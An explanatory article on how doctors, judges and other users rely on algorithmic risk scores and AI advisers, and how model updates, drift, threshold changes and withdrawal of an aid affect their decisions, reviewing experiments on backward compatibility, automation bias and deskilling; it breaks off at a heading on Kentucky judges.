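# How people rely on algorithmic scores and recommendations that change over time

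## What reliance is, and how a system's outputs come to change

Doctors, judges, lenders and welfare agencies make many decisions with the help of a computed number. The number may come from a short printed formula or a large machine-learning model, and it usually estimates a chance, such as the chance that a patient will have a heart attack within ten years, that a defendant will miss a court date, or that a borrower will stop paying. People form habits around these numbers, and institutions write rules and contracts around them. But the numbers change, sometimes deliberately, as when a committee replaces an old formula, and sometimes because the data shift or the software breaks, which can go unnoticed for months. Research on how people rely on automated systems began with cockpits and control rooms, and psychologists and computer scientists later extended it to forecasting, medicine and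 AI assistants.

### Score, threshold and recommendation

A decision aid is a system that takes in information about a case and returns output meant to guide a human decision. It usually has three layers. The score is the number the system computes for the case. The threshold is the score at which a rule or guideline switches from one action to another, and the recommendation is the action it gives for the case. An override is a human decision that departs from the recommendation.

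Take an invented patient, Anna, who is 58 and has slightly raised blood pressure. Her clinic's formula puts her ten-year risk of a heart attack at 11 per cent. The clinic's guideline has a threshold of 10 per cent, at or above which the doctor should offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, so Anna gets the offer. The clinic then switches to a newer formula, and the same measurements give 8 per cent. The offer disappears, though only the score has changed. Some months later the guideline committee lowers the threshold to 7 per cent. Anna's score is still 8, and the offer comes back. Her arteries had no part in either reversal. (The committee could also have left both numbers alone and changed the recommendation, from a prescription to a talk about diet.)

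Different people answer for the two reversals, and they need different kinds of evidence to defend themselves, though to Anna it all looks like a doctor who cannot make up his mind. Outcomes can show whether a score is any good, including whether it is calibrated, meaning that its stated risks match the observed frequencies. If it is, about 80 of every 1,000 patients with a score of 8 per cent go on to have a heart attack. The right threshold also depends on how many people one is willing to treat needlessly to prevent one heart attack, so outcomes alone cannot settle it.

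### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the observable behaviour of acting on a system's output, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review, defines trust roughly as the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. In this account, beliefs about the system shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not use it because switching it on takes too long.

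What people report about their trust in a system can also differ from how much they rely on it. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022) had more than 400 people play an online game in which they drilled for hidden oil, most of them with a system suggesting where to drill. The researchers varied the accuracy of the suggestions and measured reliance by how close each player drilled to the suggested spot. Players followed the more accurate versions of the system more closely, but their answers to a survey afterwards, about confidence and trust, matched the accuracy less well. The researchers would have missed much of what the players had picked up if they had only run the survey. The game had low stakes and needed no expertise, so the results are weak evidence of how a cardiologist, for example, would behave.

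Over-reliance means following outputs that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs that are right. Older writing calls these misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in a 1997 review of how people use automation. They traced much disuse to false alarms. Designers set an alarm without considering how rare the danger is, so most of the alarms are false and operators stop responding, which in hospitals is called alert fatigue.

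A computer can easily log how often people agree with a system, but this measure of reliance does not show whether they were right to rely on it. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80. One nurse follows it on those 80 and overrides it on the other 20. She agrees with it 80 per cent of the time and gets every case right. Her colleague follows it on 60 of the cases where it is right and on all 20 where it is wrong. He also agrees with it 80 per cent of the time, but he gets only 60 cases right, whereas following the aid every time would have got him 80. If the aid became less accurate next month and both nurses kept agreeing with it at the same rate, a chart of their agreement would not show the change.

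To tell the two nurses apart, we need the right answer for each case and preferably a record of what each nurse thought before seeing the advice, since people also agree with advice that matches what they already planned to do. Those records are rare outside laboratories. Even there, researchers have not settled on a method. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cites recent reviews that found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance over repeated encounters.

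Lee and See also describe the temporal specificity of trust, which is high when trust follows short-term changes in what a system can do and low when it reflects only the long run. This matters a good deal once a system starts to change, because a user whose trust has low temporal specificity may still trust the system based on how it worked last year.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking for oneself. Parasuraman and Riley treated over-reliance as a cause of poor monitoring and biased decisions. They listed conditions that affect monitoring: the operator's workload, the automation's reliability and consistency, and how prominently it displays its state. Lee and See described the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They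 also described paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes five experiments. In the first, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters said plainly that the gauges were always accurate but the monitor was not always right. Across 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

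Students without the monitor missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, compared with 2.44 for students with it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they underestimated the monitor's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it actually announced 94 per cent. This suggests that lowering people's opinion of a machine may not stop them from relying on it too much.

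The monitor also improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, against 83.68 for the others. An institution looking at these totals would reasonably have kept the monitor, but would also have introduced a kind of error that had hardly existed before. It is less clear whether the effect would be the same size among professionals, since the participants were undergraduates earning course credit and faced no risk of a crash.

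### Algorithm aversion

People also show the opposite tendency, often refusing to use statistical rules that predict better than human judges. Such rules do better across a wide range of tasks, by an average of 10 per cent in one meta-analysis of 136 studies. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which cites that figure, reports experiments on when people refuse. It found that people tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative, and this is what "algorithm aversion" now usually means.

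In the first of their five studies, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted each applicant's eventual class rank from the applicant's file. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were. Another saw the model's forecasts and how far off those were. A third saw both, and a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid on their own forecasts or the model's for a round of ten. The choice applied to all ten, and each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank earned a dollar.

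The model's forecasts earned an average payout of $1.78, against $1.38 for the human's. Yet people who had seen the model perform, including those who had also seen the human's forecasts, were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both had seen the model outperform the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at those people, the drop in choosing the model was statistically significant in three of the four studies that had a comparison group, but not in the fourth. Seeing the human's errors did not make people less likely to choose the human.

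The pattern held in several set-ups, including when people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task on which their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and when they chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Expectations seem to have played some part. Participants in one control group guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only six perfectly. Participants also tended to think that humans were better at learning from their mistakes.

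The model stayed the same throughout, and reliance fell because people had learned something about it. A drop in use after a real update therefore does not by itself show that the new version is worse.

Later work has narrowed the finding. The 2015 experiments offered an all-or-nothing choice, but Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. This conflicts with the aversion finding less than the titles suggest. Logg and colleagues describe the aversion experiments as tests of what people do after seeing an algorithm err, and in the 2015 data, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human. People may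 start out favouring algorithms and lose confidence after seeing them make mistakes.

People's loss of trust after seeing an error also looks less regular when they use a system many times. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each worked through 30 tasks with an AI system. After each task they learned whether the AI had been right and then stated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3 per cent of cases the stated belief did not change. When it did, it changed on average about as much as a standard rule for updating probabilities prescribes, and more surprising results were more likely to change it. Some beliefs may have changed without the stated number changing, since people round and get tired of scales. Still, the result fits poorly with the idea that one visible error is enough to make people give up on a system. De Jong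 (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, which is too short to show whether an effect persists or whether people lose the skill they would need without the aid.

### Six sources of change

Drift is a change in a system's accuracy or output pattern that comes from changes in the world or the input data while the model stays the same. Suppose Anna's clinic uses the same formula for decades. The town's air and diet improve over that time, but the formula includes neither. Patients with a score of 10 per cent now have heart attacks at a rate of 7 per cent. The developer can discover this by comparing scores with outcomes, though for a ten-year risk that means waiting ten years. A doctor with 200 such patients would see about 14 heart attacks instead of the 20 the formula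 implied. A count of that size typically varies by about four through chance, so she would have little reason to suspect a problem. Anna can't detect the drift because she has only her own outcome to go by.

In a model update, the developer deliberately retrains or replaces the model and therefore knows the date and version. A user such as a doctor may get a notice or may see no sign of the change, and a patient learns of it only if somebody tells her. Experienced users need to know the update's backward compatibility, which is the degree to which the new model stays right on the cases the old one got right. A notice that average accuracy has improved doesn't include this. A doctor who has learned where the old model was dependable will apply that knowledge to the new one, where it may no longer hold.

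Revising a formula is also a deliberate replacement, but an expert body usually publishes the new equation, so anyone can calculate the old and new scores and compare them. Doctors learn of the revision when their hospital or laboratory adopts it, and a patient who keeps her test reports may notice a jump in her score between two visits.

When a committee changes a threshold or rewrites a recommendation, the scores stay the same. The doctor can read about the change in the guideline, but the score's developer may have had no part in the decision, and checking the score's accuracy won't reveal the change. Anna sees that the advice is different, but she can't tell from the advice alone whether the score, the threshold or the recommendation changed.

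Outputs can also change because of faults, such as a wrong unit, a mislabelled field or a data feed that fails overnight. A faulty output can look like any other number. A developer can find the fault by examining the logs, and a user can catch it when the result is absurd or a second source contradicts it, though automation bias makes users less likely to check. Sometimes the person being scored has the information needed to correct the error. If the system wrongly lists Anna as a smoker, she could correct it in a minute, provided that someone shows her the inputs.

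A feedback effect occurs when people change what a score means by acting on it. Doctors give statins to patients above the threshold, the statins prevent some heart attacks, and the records then show high-scoring patients doing better than the formula predicted. In lending, borrowers can also adapt their conduct to the score. Feedback is probably the hardest change for anyone to see. The doctor sees only how her treated patients fare, and the patient cannot know what would have happened without the pill. The data look just like drift to the developer. Refitting the formula is the right repair if patients' underlying risk has fallen. But if treatment lowered the risk, refitting produces lower scores for people who need the treatment, and some of them will drop below the threshold and lose it.

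### Why institutions rely on scores that individuals doubt

In the experiments above, people were free to follow or ignore the advice. Parasuraman and Riley likewise define use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. But much reliance on scores is not voluntary in this sense. An agency may require an investigation of every case above a certain score. An investor may sign a contract to buy only loans whose borrowers exceed a minimum score. A software team may make the recommended option the default, so that a clerk who does nothing follows it. Lee and See observe that trust tends to matter less in stable organisations that run on fixed procedures.

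An employee required to use a score can act on it all day while thinking it is worthless. Overriding it may mean writing a justification or finding a supervisor. It also means that an employee who turns out to be wrong must defend their own judgement instead of pointing to the rule. Following the score doesn't protect employees completely, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite evidence that people judge professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a colleague. But professionals who consult an algorithm because a rule requires it didn't choose to do so.

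Managers also have good reasons for these arrangements. A fixed rule treats like cases alike, and an auditor can check whether staff followed it. The problem arises when the score changes and the rule does not. Anna's clinic chose its 10 per cent threshold based on the old formula's scores. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 patients were above the threshold under the old formula and 180 are above it under the new one. The clinic now offers statins to 120 fewer people, even though nobody decided to make that change, the guideline is the same and every doctor is following it.

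## Studies of users whose AI adviser is updated or withdrawn

Like Anna's clinic, individual users keep applying rules they made for the old scores, but their rules are in their heads, so no committee will revise them when the program changes. Researchers have studied the consequences mostly in online games and short tasks with paid volunteers, where they can swap the adviser when they choose and count the mistakes. There is much less evidence about professionals who lose an adviser they are used to, and the best-known study of them comes from colonoscopy clinics in Poland.

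### An update halfway through a game

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines how an update affects people who already have experience with the old model. Their shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose program predicts which discharged patients will soon be back in hospital. The program is right 95 per cent of the time, and over a year she learns she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 per cent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make mistakes she would not have made before the update.

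To test the idea, the researchers built CAJA, a web game set on an imaginary assembly line. Players judge whether each object is defective, with recommendations from an AI called Marvin. They can accept Marvin's answer or press "compute", which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Players can learn when Marvin is wrong, because its errors follow a rule based on visible features. For example, it might fail on blue squares. The researchers generated the true answers at random, so players can't learn to recognise defective objects themselves.

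Marvin, the AI adviser, was right 80 per cent of the time at first. A player who accepts every recommendation earns nothing on average, since 80 gains of 4 cents cancel 20 losses of 16 cents. A player who computes every answer instead also earns nothing. A player who knows the error rule perfectly makes $3.20 per 100 objects, so profit depends on knowing when to reject Marvin's recommendations.

Each game had 150 objects. After the 75th, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85 per cent of the time. The error rule stayed the same for one group. A second group got a compatible update, which made no new errors. For example, if Marvin used to fail on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which failed on some objects that the old version had judged correctly.

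Compatible updates raised the players' earnings. Players who got the incompatible update did worse than players who got no update, even though their version of Marvin, the AI adviser, was more accurate. Their results dropped after the update and levelled off again once they had learned the new rule.

The payoffs in the game explain much of this. For a player who knows the new rule perfectly, five extra percentage points of accuracy are worth about 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects, while one wrongly accepted recommendation costs 16 cents. The researchers chose a harsh penalty to imitate high-stakes work, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn about hospitals. With that penalty, the experiment shows that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, but it gives little evidence of how often real updates do so.

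### Measuring backward compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure the backward compatibility of an update with a score. Call the old model h₁ and the new one h₂. Then

C(h₁, h₂) = (cases that both models get right) ÷ (cases that h₁ gets right).

The score is 1 if the new model makes no new errors, and 0 if it fails on every case that the old one got right.

Suppose a doctor handles 100 cases with an AI model that is right on 80 of them. She has learned to recognise the other 20 and decides those herself, getting 18 right, so the team gets 98 right. An updated model is right on all 20 cases the old model got wrong but on only 70 of the 80 it got right, for a total of 90. Its compatibility score is 70/80, or 0.875. If she keeps following the model on the 80 familiar cases and deciding the other 20 herself, the team now gets 88 right. That is fewer than before the update, and fewer than the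 90 she would have got by following the new model on every case.

The fall lasts until she relearns. If she comes to recognise the 10 new trouble spots and decides them alone as well as she decided the old ones, she gets 9 of them right and the team reaches 99. Compared with before the update, the team gets ten fewer cases right per 100 while she relearns and one more right per 100 afterwards. If relearning takes her 100 cases, she needs about 1,000 more to make up the loss. If the developer ships another version before then, she may never make it up.

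Suppose the new model had also been right on 90 cases, but including all 80 that the old model got right. She would still get 98 right without noticing any change, and could reach 99 once she learned where to stop double-checking. The two updates are equally accurate, but the first has a compatibility score of 0.875 and the second has a score of 1.

A high score can still be the lowest one possible. In the first example, the old model is right on 80 cases and the new one on 90, so the new model's ten errors cannot bring the score below 0.875. The score also counts every case the old model got right, including any that the doctor always checked herself, where new errors do her no harm. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define local compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular user trusts the model. A developer with thousands of users can rarely know when each of them trusts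 it, so the general score is the practical substitute.

To measure how compatible ordinary updates are, the researchers trained models on 200 examples, trained new ones on 5,000, and compared them on three prediction tasks: whether convicts would reoffend, borrowers would fail to repay, and patients would die in hospital. They used logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a neural network. The accuracy columns below give the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. The figures are averages over 500 runs.

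| Task | Type of model | Old model | New model | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

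Every new model ranked cases better than its predecessor but failed on at least about a quarter of the cases its predecessor had got right. The compatibility score of 0.40 is odd, though. If the old model was right on 70 cases in 100, a score of 0.40 means the new one was right on 28 of those and at most the other 30, so at most 58 in total. Unless the old model was right on fewer than about 63 cases in 100, the new one classified fewer patients correctly even though it ranked them better. The old models were also weak, and moving from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger jump than most updates to a working product, so updates in practice may well be more compatible than these.

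### Training a model to avoid new errors

Models come out incompatible because nothing in ordinary training discourages it. A training program adds up a loss over all the examples, with a larger penalty the more confident the model is in a wrong answer, and adjusts the model to make the total smaller. The old model doesn't appear in the calculation. Bansal and colleagues add a term for it:

L_c = L + λ · D.

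Here L is the ordinary loss and D, which they call dissonance, is the same loss counted only on examples that the old model got right. The developer chooses the weight λ. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while setting it to one makes a mistake on a case the old model got right count twice as much as the same mistake on any other case.

Giving extra weight to cases the old model got right leaves relatively less for the cases it got wrong, which are where the new model could improve. When the researchers raised λ step by step, compatibility rose and accuracy hardly changed at first. Beyond roughly the middle of the curve, further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy noticeably more. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), an account by members of the same team, suggests that engineers plot this curve for each product and pick a point on it. The right point depends on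 how much harm a new error does and how quickly users can relearn, neither of which the curve shows.

The team also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predicted probabilities, on all examples or only on those the old model had got right. Both versions did worse than penalising new errors directly. The old models were less accurate and their confidence was poorly calibrated, so imitating them reproduced some of their faults.

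### Whether users know where a system fails

The argument assumes that users can recognise the region where the system errs. In the worked example, the doctor recognises all 20 of the cases the old model gets wrong. If she instead recognises only k of them and follows the model on the rest, still getting nine in ten right when she decides alone, the team gets 80 + 0.9k cases right with the old model and 90 − 0.1k just after the incompatible update. The update therefore changes the number of correct cases by 10 − k. The team gets ten fewer right if she recognises all 20, the same number if she recognises ten, and ten more if she recognises none.

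So an incompatible update does the most harm to the users who understood the old system best. Users who only had a sense that it was usually right have little to unlearn, so a more accurate model is better for them.

CAJA made it easy for players to recognize when the AI would err, because the error rule involved only two or three visible features and players learned after every object whether they had been right. Even so, Bansal and colleagues found that players had more trouble when the rule involved more features or when the AI erred on only some of the objects that fit the rule. Users may find errors harder to recognize outside the experiment, since real models often err for reasons that no user can see.

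In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) asked people to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous with help from an AI that highlighted the two features that contributed most to each prediction. In the first 15 tasks, participants repeatedly saw just three patterns, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills leading the model to predict "poisonous". The researchers then asked three multiple-choice questions about those patterns. Only 98 of the 361 participants whose data they kept answered all three correctly. The questions were about what the model would predict, which should be easier to learn than where its predictions fail, since participants never found out whether any prediction was right. These were online workers with no particular interest in mushrooms, and a specialist would presumably do better with cases from her own field. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that most users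 of a system know accurately where it makes mistakes.

### Updates that users do not notice

Users can't relearn anything if they don't realise that the system has changed. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice, using a task from a website where enthusiasts identify soldiers in photographs from the American Civil War. The software takes a portrait and returns a ranked list of similar faces, and a person decides which, if any, show the same man. The study used two Microsoft face-recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021. For a typical portrait, the old model returned about 378 candidates and the new one about 20.

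In the experiment, 252 people recruited online each completed eight searches. The software picked a model at random for each search without telling them which. After every search but the first, they rated how similar the model seemed to the previous one. The screen showed how many results each search had returned and how long it had taken, which is more help than most users get. They could also tell from the question that the model might change.

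Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.87 per cent of the time, about what they would have achieved by guessing. They said it had changed in 57 per cent of comparisons where it had and 62 per cent where it had not. These figures suggest that participants tended to answer "different" in general, and were no more likely to do so when the model really had changed, although Mohanty and colleagues describe them as better at identifying changes than at noticing when nothing had changed. Participants relied mainly on how accurate the model felt, but that also varied with the portrait, and nearly every search used a new one.

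Yet they rated the new model as more accurate without knowing which one they were rating, giving it an average of 34, against 18 for the old one, on a scale from −100 to 100. With the new model they found 62.64 per cent of the true matches in the list, compared with 56.05 per cent with the old one, and spent about 17 seconds less on each search. The proportion of their claimed matches that were correct stayed at around 81 per cent. Believing that the model had changed led them to scroll through about two more results, but otherwise made almost no difference to how they worked.

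Mohanty and colleagues call the improvement marginal and suggest that people might have done better if told to concentrate on the top of the list. Even a marginal improvement is notable, though. A shorter list with better candidates near the top helps people even if they don't know why it is shorter. In CAJA, by contrast, players had to know about the change to avoid losing money. Whether an unannounced update does harm may depend on which of these situations it resembles.

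In a second study, ten regular users of the website kept diaries for two weeks while each investigated ten photographs. They knew the website had a new model and could switch between it and the old one, but nobody told them how the two differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photographs and the old one for 27, and wanted both for the remaining 19. Several found it exhausting to look through hundreds of candidates, but one enjoyed the search and thought the shorter list spoiled it.

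They also invented explanations that contradicted one another. Some thought the new model paid more attention to eyes and noses, while another thought it concentrated on hairstyles. One believed that it read words written on the photographs. Two said the old model was slower, although the retrieval times were identical. Knowing that there had been an update did not give them an accurate picture of it. (They did have the old model to fall back on, which is rare in commercial software.)

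### When the reasons change but the advice does not

Many systems display reasons with their advice, and an update can change the reasons without changing the advice. Wang and Yin designed their mushroom experiment to isolate this kind of change. After the first 15 tasks, they told everyone that the model was being updated, staged a wait of a few seconds, and gave them 15 more tasks. All the updated models made the same predictions. For one group, the updated model highlighted the same features the old model would have. For the second group, about 60 per cent of the highlighted features matched, and for the third, about 10 per cent.

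Participants whose explanations had changed more tended to report a bigger change, though the effects were small (about a fifth of a standard deviation). They did not accept the model's predictions more or less often, and their stated trust and satisfaction did not reliably change.

A second experiment used loans, a subject on which most people have some opinions. In a pilot survey, 184 people considered income, credit score and loan size relevant to whether a borrower would default, and the month of the loan and the borrower's home state irrelevant. For some participants, the update replaced seemingly irrelevant reasons with sensible ones, and for others it did the reverse. This time, participants reported more trust and satisfaction when the new reasons agreed better with what they already believed. But Wang and Yin again found no reliable effect on how often participants followed the advice.

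Trust and reliance differ here again. Users may complain about an update whose explanations look strange but go on using the system as before, and they may approve of an update that doesn't deserve it because its explanations look plausible. Among the 98 participants who had understood the first mushroom model, those who noticed a larger change in the explanations were more likely to think the update had made the model more accurate. They received no feedback, so they had no evidence of this. Some people seem to take change itself as a sign of improvement.

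### Helping people spot a harmful update

That assumption is most harmful when an update makes the AI worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested how to counter it. The researchers analysed data from 280 people who trained an AI agent to move around a small grid, where it earned points for collecting blue and green balls and lost them for picking up red ones or stepping into lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent, corrected its moves, and then received an updated version. Each update was the agent, from a set the researchers had trained beforehand, that best agreed with the participant's corrections. The update was still often worse than the version it replaced. In a control group where updates took effect automatically, only 65 per cent of them improved the agent's average score across 18 different boards.

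The other three groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group watched the agents on the board where participants had just given corrections, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most. The researchers told everyone that an update could make the agent better or worse.

When an update had lowered the agent's average score, participants who saw the board with the greatest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected were correct 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. An update chosen to fit their corrections often did help on that board, and they were better than the others at judging whether it had, but the board was not representative of the agent's overall performance. They also gave higher ratings when asked whether the demonstration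 had helped them see the effect of their corrections.

This is the most practical result among the update experiments, but the method relies on knowing the true scoring rule. The researchers had written that rule themselves and used it to find the board where two agents' scores differ most. A hospital comparing two versions of a diagnostic model can easily find the patients on whom the versions disagree, but it may have to wait months to learn which version was right.

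### How past experience slows relearning

Even a user who sees an updated system fail may be slow to change her mind. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports the experiment behind the "Belief Update Gate" analysis. Participants worked on grammar, travel planning and questions about images with the same AI, which was more accurate on some tasks than on others. The AI was not updated, but moving to a new task posed a similar problem because the AI's past record was no longer a good guide.

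People carried their beliefs about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. Someone who ended one task believing the AI was ten percentage points more accurate began the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational, arguing that a rational user would start afresh with each task. That seems too strict, because a system that is good at grammar may well be better than average at other things. These beliefs mattered because they were the main influence on whether people let the AI make the next decision.

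Within each task, beliefs moved in the right direction at about half the rate that a standard rule prescribes. The rule is

new belief = (S × old belief + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures),

where S expresses how firmly the person holds the old belief, as a number of imagined past cases. The average of one half is so low mainly because of the many unchanged beliefs that the "Belief Update Gate" paper found. For somebody designing an update, the more pressing problem may therefore be getting users to reconsider in the first place.

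The formula also shows why long experience could make users slower to adjust when an update makes a system worse. Suppose two users both believe a system is right 80 per cent of the time. An update reduces its accuracy to 50 per cent, and each user then sees five successes and five failures. If the first user has little experience, with an S of 10, her belief falls to 65 per cent. If the second has experience equivalent to 500 cases, his falls only to 79.4 per cent. He is following the rule correctly, but the rule assumes the system has stayed the same, so it counts his 500 cases with the old model as evidence about the new one. A notice that the model has changed would give him a reason to discount those cases.

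The timing of errors may affect reliance as well as their number. The "Belief Update Gate" paper summarises work by Kahr and colleagues, who found that both a model's accuracy and a person's earlier experience with it strongly affect reliance. Wang and Yin cite two other studies in which a good first impression was crucial for trust. In one of them, people with expertise in the subject adjusted their trust as they watched the system perform. An error in the first week may therefore reduce users' trust more than the same error a year later. Errors caused by an update usually occur late, when users have the most reason to dismiss them as bad luck.

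### When the aid is taken away

After an AI adviser is withdrawn, people may do the work less well than they did before they had its help. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined this possibility at four Polish centres. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

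The researchers compared only unassisted examinations, from the three months before AI assistance was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after it, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the result can't be explained by trainees who had never learned to manage without help.

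Whether a patient got the AI depended on the date, which makes it less likely that doctors saved it for difficult patients. But nobody randomised the comparison that matters, between before and after. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things may have differed between the autumn of 2021 and the following winter, including the reasons patients came in. The doctors also seem to have been busier, since the total number of examinations, including those assisted by AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Data from the same months at centres that did not introduce the system would have helped to separate these explanations.

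Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they had done thousands of times. They may instead have got used to a screen that marked the growths for them and searched less carefully on the days when it didn't. That would be closer to automation bias than to forgetting. A reminder or a slower examination might fix it, whereas lost skill would require retraining. The doctors were also still using the AI on other days, so the study describes people who alternate between working with and without help. A clinic that permanently loses its system after five years could do better or worse.

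A stronger test would introduce the AI at different centres at randomly chosen times and track unassisted detection at all of them, ideally with recordings that show how long each doctor spent looking. The Polish result alone is enough to justify monitoring unassisted performance wherever such systems are in use, but not to estimate how much skill doctors lose by using them.

### What a single session leaves out

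The Polish study covers people doing their own jobs for months. The diary study lasted only two weeks. Wang and Yin's participants spent a median of 12.5 minutes on the mushroom task, and Solomon and colleagues' spent about 25 minutes on the grid. These experiments can show that people misjudge a change within minutes of encountering it, but they can't show what happens to people who go through one update after another. De Jong's objection to short experiments also applies to them.

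It is hard to say in which direction the results would shift over longer periods. A user with years of experience has firmer habits than someone who has judged 75 imaginary objects, and she often gets slower feedback. CAJA players learned at once that Marvin had been wrong. A doctor who relies on a prediction of readmission learns weeks later, and if she has put the patient on a special programme, she never learns what would have happened without it. On the other hand, professionals talk to each other. Someone who notices that the program has started to fail on elderly patients can warn a whole department, which players working alone at home could not do. Researchers can follow the same people for years through records of real decisions, such as those that courts keep on judges and risk scores.

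### Notices and cautious updates

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi et al., 2019), which predates most of the evidence on updates, proposed 18 guidelines for products that use AI. Under the two that deal directly with updates, designers should limit disruptive changes when they update a system's behaviour, and tell users when the system adds or changes capabilities. To check the guidelines, 49 design practitioners applied them to 20 popular products. This tested whether designers could understand the guidelines and recognise examples of them, but not whether users who are notified of a change make better decisions.

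CAJA directly supports cautious updating, but it found harm only when users knew where the old system failed and new errors led to large losses. The evidence for notifying users is less direct, because none of the experiments above gave the same update to two groups and told only one of them. Wang and Yin told all their participants. Mohanty and colleagues told the diary keepers and not the people in the online experiment, but the diary keepers were also enthusiasts who chose their own photographs and could go back to the old model. In the grid experiment, the participants who received only a notice ended up with the worst agents, averaging 8.11 points against 9.77 for those who saw the most revealing comparison. But they also had no chance to reject an update, so the difference can't all be due to what they were told. Solomon and colleagues cite work by Pareek and colleagues (2024) in which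 simply telling users about an update helped to repair trust after failures, though this benefits users only if the update had fixed something.

A bare notice probably still helps, because experienced users learn from it that their old evidence is out of date. To know what to do differently, they would need to be told where the new model fails. In the doctor's case, "accuracy has risen from 95 to 98 per cent" would make her more confident just when she needs to be careful, while "the new version makes more errors on patients over 75" would let her adjust the same day. Bansal and colleagues point out that such a summary is often impossible to write, since an update can change a model's behaviour in ways that match no category a person would recognise. They add that developers may update too often to retrain users each time. Mohanty and colleagues note that thorough testing in every specialised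 setting is expensive, which is one reason developers release updates with little or no explanation.

One partial remedy is for the system to display its confidence in each prediction, which helps if the confidence is calibrated, but often it is not. Another is for the developer to keep the old version available for a while, as the photograph website did, so that users can compare the two on their own cases. A hospital can also run both versions on last year's patients, whose outcomes it already knows, and give doctors a list of the patients for whom only the old version was right. Someone is then likely to notice if, for example, most of the patients on the list are elderly.

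## Risk scores for judges in Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky's courts record every felony and misdemeanour case in the state, so researchers can track judges' real decisions with a risk score over many years. In 2011 the state changed the advice attached to the score but not the score itself, and in 2013 it replaced the score too. Virginia had introduced a risk score in felony sentencing about a decade earlier. Judges in both states could overrule the advice, and when it was lenient they did so more than half the time.

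### How the score reached a Kentucky judge

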